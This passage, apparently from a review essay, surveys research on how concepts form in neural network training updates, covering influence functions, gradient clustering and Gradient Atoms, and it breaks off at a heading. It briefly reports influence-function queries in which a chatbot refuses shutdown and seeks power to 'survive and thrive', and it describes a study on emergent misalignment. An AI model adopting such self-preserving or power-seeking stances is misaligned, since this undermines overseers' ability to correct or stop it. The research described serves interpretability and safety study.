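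Later work extends the theory to language. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same kind of solution to models that predict words, again with squared error, and finds concepts among the main components of the data's statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Words close together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart proved that, if this tendency falls off steadily with distance, the strongest components of the co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches and weaker ones separate finer branches. They found this pattern in word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, and in the output embeddings of the language model Gemma 2B. In both, one component separated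 animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Real text thus seems to have the ordering of strengths that the theory of Saxe and colleagues requires. But Nava and Wyart studied the vectors only after training, so their result does not show that Gemma learned the broad distinctions first.

### What one large step can do

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first step of a nonlinear network and found a much purer update. Their network has one layer of hidden neurons and learns to output a number. They keep the output weights at their random starting values and take one step on the first layer, using all the training examples at once. A gradient from many examples can have a high rank, but in this setting it is almost exactly a single outer product:

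first gradient ≈ constant × (sum of inputs, each multiplied by its label) × (output weights)

The vector in the first bracket points in the direction along which the inputs correlate most with the labels. Every neuron's weights move along this same direction, by an amount proportional to the neuron's output weight, because the untrained network outputs values near zero and the error on each example is therefore roughly its label. The slope of the nonlinear function varies between neurons and examples, but in a large network only its average contributes much. The relative error of the approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

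This direction is visible in the new weights only if the step is large enough, because the old weights are random and hide the effect of a small step. Take a network with as many neurons as inputs and unlimited data, and let θ be the step size multiplied by the linear parts of the nonlinear function and of the target. Up to θ = 1, the strongest direction in the new weights has no alignment with the target's linear part. At θ = 2, the cosine between the two is 0.87 (1 would mean they point the same way). The update has no such threshold, because the step size changes only its length. Comparing the weights before and after the step could therefore reveal a direction that inspecting the new weights alone would miss.

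This is the clearest case of a concept located in one step, but the step aligns only with the linear part of the target, which is the part a weighted sum of the inputs can express. A category defined by two inputs having the same sign has no linear part, so the theorem does not show that the step aligns with it. Ba and colleagues also proved that after a small step, the network's features with newly fitted output weights still cannot outperform the best linear model of the raw inputs. They can outperform it for some targets after a much larger step, whose size grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

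The assumptions are strong. The inputs are independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, so they contain no clusters to discover, and the concept comes only from the labels. The numbers of examples, inputs and neurons grow together towards infinity. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, nothing is labelled "animal", and the category emerges because the canary and the salmon share properties.

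### Word statistics in a transformer's early updates

Language models have no labels for most concepts either. Im and colleagues derived what the first updates contain in a transformer with attention layers only, trained on ordinary text. They expanded the gradient into a series and kept the leading term, which is the largest one early in training. The leading terms are built from three tables of word statistics:

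- The bigram table records how often one word directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary.
- The interchangeability table is the bigram table multiplied by itself. Two words score high if the same words tend to come before them.
- The context table records how often one word appears anywhere earlier in the text than another.

The middle table comes closest to an abstract category. Suppose one story contains "felt happy" and another contains "felt sad". Each story contributes one entry to the bigram table. The product of these entries links "happy" to "sad", so the link requires both stories. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words most interchangeable with "happy" included "sad", "excited", "scared" and "proud". The category is something like "words for feelings", and it includes opposites because they fill the same gaps in sentences.

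Starting from weights of zero, the first step only adds a multiple of the bigram table to the output matrix. The second step also changes the value matrices, which determine what attention passes on from earlier words. The leading term of the value matrices combines the context and bigram tables. The matrices that decide which words to attend to do not change until the third step, and only their leading term contains the interchangeability table directly. The table also arises when the network multiplies a value matrix by the output matrix. In that case, the link between "happy" and "sad" exists only in the product, so a search that examined each matrix's update separately would miss it.

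Im and colleagues tested these formulas on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. For their settings, the theorem guarantees a close match for only five steps, but the cosines between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 throughout 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, the cosines were still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, which is equivalent to narrowing the choice from 3,000 equally likely words to about 210. The model still predicted poorly, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that a model learns later. Im and colleagues also report strong early agreement in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B.

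Removing the leading term from the trained output matrix gave a loss of 8.29, slightly worse than guessing evenly among all 3,000 words. Removing it from single value matrices raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from attention matrices raised the loss by at most 0.012. This shows that the trained model depends on the bigram statistics. It is weaker evidence about interchangeability, because the attention matrices hardly mattered and the results don't include a comparison with removing a random part of equal size.

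The theory also assumes that each step uses the whole data set, so even the first step averages over every story. A step on one ordinary batch would contain a noisier version of the same tables.

### A test of which statistics matter

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, varied the statistics one at a time. They trained small models on sums such as 105 + 11 + 14 and checked whether the vectors for the numbers 11 to 20 ended up in numerical order. In one version, different numbers led to different ranges of answers. In another, every number had the same range of answers but appeared alongside different numbers. A linear model put the vectors in order in both versions, but more slowly in the second.

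The third version used modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Every number had the same range of answers and the same partners, so the numbers differed only in which partner went with which answer. The linear model failed to learn the task, and its vectors all ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. A network with a nonlinear layer learned the task and eventually put the vectors in order. Linear theories can therefore explain concepts that show up in simple pairings, but not those that show up only in combinations. Grammatical rules that depend on several words at once may well be of this second kind.

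### Categories that fade

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that a category built up by training can later disappear, which does not happen in any of the theories so far. The paper starts with a puzzle about long texts. Two words become interchangeable when they share neighbours, but a context of thousands of words almost never occurs twice, so each long context has just one next word. An earlier theory, neural collapse, predicts that when a network trains to completion on such data with equally common labels, all examples with the same label end up with the same activation. Different labels end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

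Zhao and colleagues built three artificial languages with categories they knew in advance. In the simplest, each input consists of a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape. For example, the correct output for "768 dark-red small-circle" is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight labels, with 100 inputs for each. Nothing in the labels marks "red circle" as closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

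Researchers trained transformers of many sizes and measured how similar the final-layer activations were for every pair of inputs. They compared these similarities with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity equals the number of shared attributes, so a red circle and a red square score 1. In the label pattern, only inputs with the same label are similar.

| Language | What determines the output | Inputs | Categories clear after about |
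|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | Colour and shape | 800 | 30 updates |
| Simple sentences | Class of the subject and class of the verb | 10,000 | 600 updates |
| Nested phrases | Class of one earlier word, picked out by the sentence's tree structure | 2,000 | 800 updates |

In each language, the correlation with the semantic pattern rose early, in some models almost to 1, and later declined. The correlation with the label pattern grew as training continued. Larger models generally showed both changes more strongly, so the early categories were not a side effect of limited capacity. The same rise and fall appeared when Zhao and colleagues compared only inputs with different labels, so the models were not merely grouping inputs with the same answer. The decline in the semantic correlation was incomplete in the nested language, where the narrowest models kept most of their semantic structure.

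To see how early the categories begin, they analysed a simpler model that adds up its input entries and scales the result to a standard length. With 100 inputs per label, as in the colour language, the first step moves the activation for a red circle by an amount proportional to

201 × (direction for "red circle") + 100 × (sum of the directions for the four labels that share its colour or shape)

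The three remaining labels contribute nothing. Every red input changes the same weights, so the activation moves about half as strongly towards "red square" as towards the correct label. The formula holds if the model's first predictions are nearly even and its activations have similar lengths and are not yet aligned with the correct answers.

The simplified model receives "red" as a ready-made input entry, so its single step uses an existing shared feature rather than creating one, even though the result looks like an abstract category. The transformers had the harder task of grouping dark red, light red and medium red, which took about 30 updates, each computed from all 800 inputs. The evidence from this study therefore suggests that a network learns a category the input does not already mark through a short series of steps rather than a single one.

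The network of Saxe and colleagues keeps the animal category because the correct answers for the canary and the salmon share an output, the ability to move. In the colour language the labels share nothing, so the model can eventually fit them without any trace of colour in its final layer. Zhao and colleagues proved that their simplified model, which scales activations to a standard length, ends in the label pattern if it reaches the best possible solution. Without that scaling, it keeps the categories.

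The fading is a practical problem for anyone who compares a model before and after training. The accumulated update over all 10,000 steps would combine the formation of the colour categories, which happens in the first 30, with later changes that weaken them in the final layer. Earlier layers may be a better place to look, since in the colour language they sometimes kept the categories after the final layer had lost them. It is less clear how often categories fade in real language models. The artificial languages required thousands of passes through the same small data set, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only a few times and may never reach the stage at which categories fade.

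## Evidence from tracing behaviour back to training examples

Large language models are too complicated for exact solutions like those in the previous section, but researchers can take a trained model's output, estimate which training texts made it more likely, and divide each text's effect among the layers. The usual tool is the influence function, a statistical method from the 1970s.

### The formula

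Suppose a model had one more text among its N training texts. How much more likely would it be to give a particular answer? Retraining the model for every candidate text would cost far too much, so an influence function estimates the result from the trained model. It treats the trained weights as the lowest point of the average loss, which an extra text shifts slightly. The text pulls the weights against its own gradient g. The other training texts pull them back, more strongly in directions where their average loss curves steeply. The weights settle where the two pulls balance:

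change in weights ≈ −(1/N) × H⁻¹ × g

H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's curvature with an entry for every pair of weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction. To get from weights to behaviour, multiply this change by q, the gradient of the answer's log probability:

change in log probability ≈ −(1/N) × q · (H⁻¹ × g)

Without H⁻¹, this is an overlap between two gradients, as in the transfer rule for a single training step.

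The curvature correction can change which weights appear to account for an effect. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, the new text's gradient entries for them are 10 and 1, and both entries of q are −1. The raw overlap is 10 + 1, so the first weight seems to account for 91 percent of the effect. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.1 + 1, so the second weight accounts for 91 percent. The first weight has the larger gradient but hardly moves, because moving it would sharply raise the loss on the other training texts. Dividing by the exact curvature also cancels arbitrary choices of scale, such as doubling the entry for bird in the earlier example.

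### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They replace H with a version that has no negative curvature and add a small constant so that flat directions don't produce very large changes.

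EK-FAC then treats each weight matrix as independent of the others, so the total influence is a sum with one term per matrix. Within a matrix, it treats activations and error signals as statistically independent. Since the gradient for one token is the outer product of these two vectors, two small tables can describe the curvature. Table A records how the activations vary together, and table S records how the error signals do. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each. The last step, the eigenvalue correction, measures the curvature again along each combination of the main directions of A and S, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

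Before that last step, and without the added constant, the influence of one token on another has the same form as the transfer rule:

influence is proportional to (x_a · A⁻¹x_b) × (δ_a · S⁻¹δ_b)

A feature that is active for nearly every token has a large entry in A, so it counts for less. In the earlier example, this would reduce the part of the update that affected "hammer" only because it is a noun.

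Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates by training networks a little further on a new example while penalising movement away from the final weights and outputs. EK-FAC predicted the results better than the raw overlap of gradients, and about as well as a much slower established method. In a model with 810 million weights, the texts with the highest raw overlap had no noticeable connection to the query.

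### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, far larger than any network in earlier influence studies. For each query (a prompt and an answer), they searched at least ten million passages of pretraining text for those that most raised the answer's probability.

In one query, a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with the query. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer wants its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. A word problem about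 selling clips showed the same difference. The smallest model's list included a legal text about the clips on an elevator, while the largest model's included a passage that adds up how many friends four girls have.

These comparisons depend on people reading lists of passages and judging what they have in common. In a more controlled test, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that most influenced each model on each of two queries, then measured the influence of those passages on the same query translated into Korean and Turkish. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size. A translated query shares almost no words with the English passages, so the larger models' gradients must overlap through something more abstract than surface form. But the test covered only two queries, and each model was tested with its own ten passages per query.

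No single passage accounted for an answer. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage reached an influence of 1, which would mean that one extra copy of the passage multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

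### Which layers the influence passes through

EK-FAC gives each matrix its own term, so a passage's influence can be divided among layers. Grosse and colleagues did this in the largest model for 50 queries with 500 passages each, grouping the layers into nine blocks. On average, the influence was spread almost evenly over the blocks.

The average combines queries with different patterns. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. For answers in which the chatbot played a hostile AI, influence was also mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers. The patterns in the smallest model were roughly similar but less consistent.

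They also ranked passages by their influence through only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top passages for the lower and upper thirds both contained that phrase. The top passage for the middle third discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without using the phrase. In another query, a chatbot says it wants power in order to "survive and thrive". The top passage for the upper layers was a management text about organisations that survive and thrive, while the top passage for the middle layers explained why a machine might disable its own off switch.

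The layer scores from Grosse and colleagues suggest that the abstract part of an update lies mostly in the middle layers, but they don't meet the tests for localisation. The scores divide an estimated effect among the layers by assuming that layers don't interact. Grosse and colleagues did not check whether changes to the middle layers are necessary for the effect, or sufficient on their own. They also studied only the MLP weights, so the scores exclude the attention matrices and the embeddings.

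Later studies mostly also point to the middle layers. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) scores each layer by how strong its gradients are and how stable they remain when the surface form changes. The middle layers of Llama-2-7B scored highest, and choosing fine-tuning data by their gradients gave the best results. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to training data, used influence scores from different layers to find the harmful examples, removed 30 percent of the data and retrained. Early and middle attention layers worked best in Mistral 7B, while the last quarter of the layers worked best in the smaller RoBERTa-Large. In Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers did better than random removal. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly, so the choice of layer largely determines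 which examples appear influential.

The even spread is harder to generalise. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) measured the raw gradient on web text and found a sharp peak at the output matrix, with only a few percent in each inner layer. This is compatible with the result from Grosse and colleagues, who left out the output matrix and corrected for curvature, but it means that "evenly spread" describes corrected influence within the MLPs and not the size of the whole gradient. According to the same paper, a large gradient is also not enough to identify relevant examples, because relevance depends on how the gradients of different examples compare.

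### Facts with the word order reversed

Grosse and colleagues noticed that influential training passages nearly always mentioned things in the same order as the query. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", these passages put the office before the name, even when their wording varied a lot. The researchers tested this with two invented facts that no model could already have learned: that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and that gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

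They wrote many variants of each sentence and computed each variant's influence on the original. Rewordings still had high influence as long as the name came last, while variants without the name had almost none. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence was much lower. Deleting the words about the presidency did not reduce it further, so the remaining influence came from the name rather than the fact.

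Translation showed the same effect. Passages that gave English sentences followed by Mandarin translations influenced a query that also put English before Mandarin. Swapping the two languages usually cut the influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example it fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text produced alone.

To explain this, Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes the words it has already read starting in the lower layers, and predicts the next word in the upper layers. In the normal order, an update links a lower-layer representation of the office to an upper-layer prediction of the name. In the reversed order, the name is in the context and the model predicts the office. The two updates then change different weights, although a person would say they teach the same fact.

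The transfer rule requires both the activations and the error signals to overlap, so we would expect a similar result even within one layer. The reversed sentence never pairs a context about Astrobia with an error signal towards "Zorald". It does pair "Zorald" with an error signal towards "Pfaff", which may explain the remaining influence.

Grosse and colleagues caution that they measured influence around the final weights, and that full training might still connect the two orders. Other evidence makes this less likely for ordinary training. Researchers had independently found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce A when given B, which is called the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to left-to-right training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations, and finds that showing a model both orders almost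 removes it. Some methods that train a model to predict hidden words from the text on both sides also remove it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign of a single representation serving both directions in models trained this way. Their probes and distance measurements suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries. A fact may therefore have no single location in an update, even when the model can state it both ways.

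### Do influential examples contain the concept?

Influence scores are estimates, and a text might score highly for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a given grammatical construction or fact, then trained one small GPT-2 model on the full data and another on the remainder. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each item contained that construction or fact.

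The share was as high as 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30 percent for pronouns such as "himself" and 35 percent for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can support "The boy hurt himself", since both require a pronoun that matches the boy. The results for facts were closer to word matching. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. A curvature correction similar to EK-FAC gave the best results for grammar, and uncorrected gradients gave the worst results throughout. The models were small, and each was trained only once.

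Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such indirectly relevant sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they set aside all the sentences that their filters recognised as direct examples. From the rest of a corpus of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, they removed the 60,000 with the most influence on the rule, and retrained. For every rule in all five models they trained, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items reduced accuracy less than removing the most influential ones.

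The effect was also specific to each rule. Removing a rule's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another rule's evidence lowered it by 0.3. The drops were generally largest for rules that the models had not learned well. The influential sentences shared part of the rule's structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. This is the best evidence so far that gradients for a grammatical rule overlap through structure and not only words.

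*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports an apparently opposite result for images. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained probes for two concepts, snakes and the boundary between a finely patterned region and a smooth one. They estimated how much each training image contributed to the probes' predictions, removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks and trained new probes. The new probes were as accurate as the originals. They conclude that a concept's location does not depend on a few special examples.

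The result supports the claim about examples better than the claim about location. The study probed the retrained networks at only one layer, where both concepts had been easiest to read, so it could not show whether either had become more readable elsewhere. The test set for the boundary concept had 20 images. The study also trained the new probes on the original concept images, including any removed from the network's training data, so the probes could have recognised snakes by features the network had learned from other images. Dai and colleagues measured the behaviour itself, which may be why they found an effect. Both results are compatible with the network learning a concept from many examples together, so that removing a small number has little effect.

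### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

Standard influence functions start from one particular answer, which always contains much besides the concept of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a direction v in a layer's activations that represents the concept, found with a probe or a similar method. It replaces q in the influence formula with the gradient of v · a, where a is the layer's activation. The result estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, whatever words the model then uses.

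Researchers tested concept influence on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets that were half harmful, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, and retrained without the top ones. On all four data sets, this reduced bad behaviour more than filtering with standard influence functions did. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model behave worse than training on everything. For a question about revenge whose answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the examples ranked highest by standard influence were about legal terms and tax relief, while those ranked highest by concept influence were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

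The advantage was less clear on real conversation data, where a much simpler filter that only measures how far an example's activation lies along v did best overall. But on data with mistakes in mathematics problems, this filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, while the gradient methods still worked.

Kowal and colleagues also derive an intermediate method that leaves out the curvature and the differences between inputs. This reduces concept influence to v · δ, the overlap between the concept's direction and the error signal at that layer. In a training step, an error signal along v pushes the weights below that layer to produce more or less of the concept. The method cannot detect changes in later layers, however much they affect the behaviour, because an activation depends only on the weights up to its own layer.

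On three of the four data sets, concept influence and standard influence correlated only moderately (0.37 to 0.45). *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that relying on one kind of attribution can give an incomplete view of the data's effects.

### Influence changes during training

All the influence scores so far describe small changes around a trained model's weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their method to miss large reorganisations of what a model represents and the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that work together on a task. If an abstract category forms in either of these ways, influence scores calculated at the end of training may attribute it to the wrong examples.

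*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) showed that a training example's influence can switch from helpful to harmful as a network learns. The paper studied the kind of two-matrix network whose learning dynamics Saxe and colleagues had solved, and estimated influence throughout training with a method that does not require the weights to be at a minimum. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about sparrows. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on sparrows. The influence peaked as the network started to learn each new distinction.

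Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern. A score computed while the network is separating mammals from birds would therefore count the dog as harmful to learning about sparrows, although it had earlier helped the network learn the animal category they share. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed examples only briefly, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the predicted peak. In language models, they also found that the influence between tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, changed abruptly at known stages of learning.

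## Evidence from sorting gradients without labels

Researchers can compute one gradient per example, group the gradients by similarity, and then read the examples in each group to find out what they have in common. This could turn up categories that nobody thought to look for. Influence functions, by contrast, start from something a researcher has already chosen, such as an answer or a direction that represents "evil".

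Under the transfer rule, if examples are grouped by similar gradients, a small training step on one would also help with the others in its group. But a clustering algorithm returns groups for any data, including noise.

### Early attempts

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, and they clustered gradients to find them. They used the smallest of the Pythia open language models, which has 19 million weights, not counting embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above 90 percent, scaled their gradients to the same length, and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters based on the angle between each pair of gradients.

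In most clusters, every example had the same target token. We would expect this from the formula for the error signal at the output, because examples with the same target all push towards the same embedding. Michaud and colleagues read these clusters and found that the examples usually also shared the same reason for that token. A few clusters were more abstract. In one, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers, and the correct number differed between examples.

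*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a forum post, describes an experiment on updates recorded throughout a training run. The model had three layers and 12.2 million weights, and was trained on Wikipedia articles with plain gradient descent. The experimenters split each update into the contributions of single passages, selected the largest changes, and listed the words that were unusually common in the passages responsible. For one neuron in the last layer, the list included "war". Setting that neuron to zero changed the prediction in 56 percent of the cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the zeroing. The neuron's activations on "war" looked ordinary, so the updates provided a clue that the activations did not.

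The same neuron also affected "film", "song" and "road", so it was not specific to war. The method picked out 46 neurons, of which 23 had some connection to particular words, which are surface forms rather than concepts. All 23 were in the last layer. According to the post, its search would also miss concepts spread thinly over many neurons.

The experimenters first tried to match whole updates to whole batches and found no discernible relationship. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar problem when a network learns several tasks at once. Adding the tasks' gradients together hid the directions of known features, and decomposing each task's gradients separately recovered them. The paper also compares probes for known features with the main directions in a series of gradients and in the optimiser's updates.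 The directions from the gradients matched the probes much better. A concept may therefore be hard to find in a combined update even when it is easy to find among the gradients of single examples.

### Grouping tokens by their role

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found many more abstract groups using a method related to gradient clustering. They let the weights of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight model, drift at random around their trained values. For each token in its context, they measured how changes in each attention head coincided with changes in the loss on that token. These measurements, one per head, are called the token's susceptibilities. In a simple enough loss landscape, clusters of susceptibilities and clusters of gradients would be formally related.

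Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens from web pages, code, legal documents and scientific papers, and found 510 clusters. The same token often fell into different clusters depending on its function. For example, asterisks that meant multiplication were in a different cluster from asterisks that marked italics. Different tokens with the same function were grouped together. One cluster contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contained names of months and seasons. In most of the 30 random clusters they checked, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the examples.

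As a control, the researchers linked each token to its nearest neighbours and measured the share of a cluster's links that led outside it. This share is close to 1 for random groups, but for the clusters from Pythia-14M it stayed well below 1, even when they recomputed the links with larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters are therefore not quirks of one small network, though they may still reflect the data more than how any particular model works, since all these models learned from the same text. Most of the categories concern grammar, punctuation or notation, as we would expect from a model as small as Pythia-14M.

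### More than one mechanism per example

Clustering puts each example in exactly one group. This suits examples that depend on a single skill, but Michaud and colleagues thought most tokens depend on several, and they called their assumption probably unrealistic.

In the menu model, a cluster's average gradient can mix concepts. Suppose the gradient for a savoury nut dish is one unit of a "nuts" direction, and the gradient for almond cake is one unit of "nuts" plus one unit of a "dessert" direction at right angles to it. If both gradients fall in the same cluster, their average contains half as much "dessert" as "nuts". Giving every combination its own cluster would avoid the mixing, but ten properties that occur in pairs make 45 combinations.

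Matena and Raffel make this objection and another in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, a later version of work from 2023. The gradient of the loss depends only on the answer counted as correct, so it contains little information about what inclined the model towards other answers. Researchers had therefore applied clustering only to tokens that the model predicted confidently, which favours simple patterns.

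Their method replaces each gradient with a matrix that covers every possible answer. For an example and an answer y, let g_y be the gradient of the log probability of y. The example's Fisher matrix is

F = sum over all answers y of p(y) × (outer product of g_y with itself)

where p(y) is the model's probability for y. Up to sign, g_y is the loss gradient the example would have if y were the target, so F combines the updates that all the possible targets would cause. It also measures sensitivity. If the weights change by a small vector d, the model's output probabilities for this example change by about ½ × d · (F × d). The unit here is KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

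Matena and Raffel then approximate every example's matrix with the same set of directions h₁, h₂ and so on:

F ≈ w₁ × (outer product of h₁ with itself) + w₂ × (outer product of h₂ with itself) + …

Each h is a direction in weight space. The coefficients w differ between examples and cannot be negative, so almond cake can have a positive coefficient for both "nuts" and "dessert". F has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it far too large to store. The method therefore compresses each gradient to at most about 16,000 numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves overlaps. It then reconstructs the directions in the full weight space, on the assumption that each one involves few weights.

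Tests of the method used a language model with 360 million weights and four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, assigning a question to one of ten topics, recognising which of 151 requests a user is making, and answering trivia questions. In one component, the top examples were all questions about losing weight quickly. In another, they were all questions about the year someone died, such as Stalin or Shakespeare. Human reviewers saw a common theme in 78 percent of the components for the topic task and 90 percent of those for trivia, compared with at most 3 percent of random groups.

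The table compares these components with clusters of gradients. The columns headed "one answer" give the percentage of groups in which the model gave the same answer to all 16 top examples. Matena and Raffel computed the disruption ratio by moving the weights along a group's direction, then dividing the average change in predictions on the group's top examples by the average change on random examples.

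| Task | Clusters, one answer | Fisher components, one answer | Clusters, disruption ratio | Fisher components, disruption ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100.0 | 69.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Topics | 99.9 | 35.7 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Requests | 96.9 | 22.9 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Trivia | 75.5 | 27.4 | 33.0 | 45.1 |

Clustering mostly grouped examples by the model's answer. The Fisher components often grouped examples with different answers, and some matched the correct labels more closely than the model's answers did. For 15 percent of the components on film reviews, the top examples all had the same correct label even though the model's answers to them differed. No cluster had this property on any of the three tasks with fixed labels. Such a component is better evidence for a concept like "negative review" than a group of examples with the same output, because a shared output token cannot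 explain why its top examples belong together.

A further experiment supports this reading. Without any worked examples in its prompt, the model judged only 63.8 percent of the reviews correctly. Matena and Raffel labelled a component positive or negative if at least three quarters of its top examples had that true label. They then classified each review by adding up its coefficients for each kind of component. This got 88.7 percent right, close to the model's 91.6 percent with six worked examples. Clusters of gradients did nearly as well, at 84.8 percent. The sensitivities of the weights therefore contained information about sentiment that the model's answers did not reflect.

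The disruption ratios are causal evidence, and the top examples were no more sensitive to weight changes in general than random ones. But the test examples were the same ones that defined each component, so the ratios do not show that the effect carries over to new wordings. The experiments only disrupt predictions, so they also do not test sufficiency.

When Matena and Raffel allowed more components, general components tended to split into several specific ones. Whether a broad concept has its own direction or is divided among several may therefore depend partly on how many components the researcher chooses.

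### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) also represents each example as a combination of components, but it decomposes ordinary loss gradients from fine-tuning data. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a chat model with four billion weights, on 5,000 instructions with responses, covering arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code, creative writing and other tasks. The fine-tuning changed only low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to two of the attention matrices in each of the 34 layers and have 2.2 million weights in total.

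After the fine-tuning, Rosser computed the gradient for each of the 5,000 documents. These gradients show where further training on each document would move the adapters, not the steps that trained the model.

The next stage corrects for curvature. Rosser used EK-FAC, the approximation from the work on influence functions, to find the main directions of curvature in each adapter matrix. For each matrix, Rosser kept the top 50 and rescaled the gradient along each of them:

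corrected component = component / √(curvature + ε)

Influence functions divide by the curvature. Here the correction divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature, so multiplying two gradients to get their overlap divides by the full curvature. The overlap between two corrected documents is therefore roughly the influence of one on the other. Across the 136 adapter matrices, the projection shrinks each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. This may discard something important, because the projection keeps the steepest directions, and in the earlier example with two weights, the weight with the lower curvature accounted for most of the effect.

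Rosser then scaled every corrected gradient to length 1 and trained a sparse dictionary, which is a set of directions chosen so that a few of them add up to approximately any given gradient:

document's gradient ≈ a₁ × (atom 1) + a₂ × (atom 2) + … + a₅₀₀ × (atom 500)

A penalty on the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. With the penalty Rosser chose, a typical atom had a nonzero coefficient in about 100 documents. A penalty one tenth as large gave atoms that each covered about half the data, and a penalty ten times as large set every coefficient to zero.

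Rosser measured each atom's coherence by taking the 20 documents that used it most and averaging the cosine between every pair of their original gradients. Coherence is 1 if all 20 gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because it is calculated from the full gradients, compression alone cannot produce a high score. Reversing the projection turns an atom back into v, a change to all 2.2 million adapter weights that can be added to or subtracted from the model at any strength.

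### What the atoms contained

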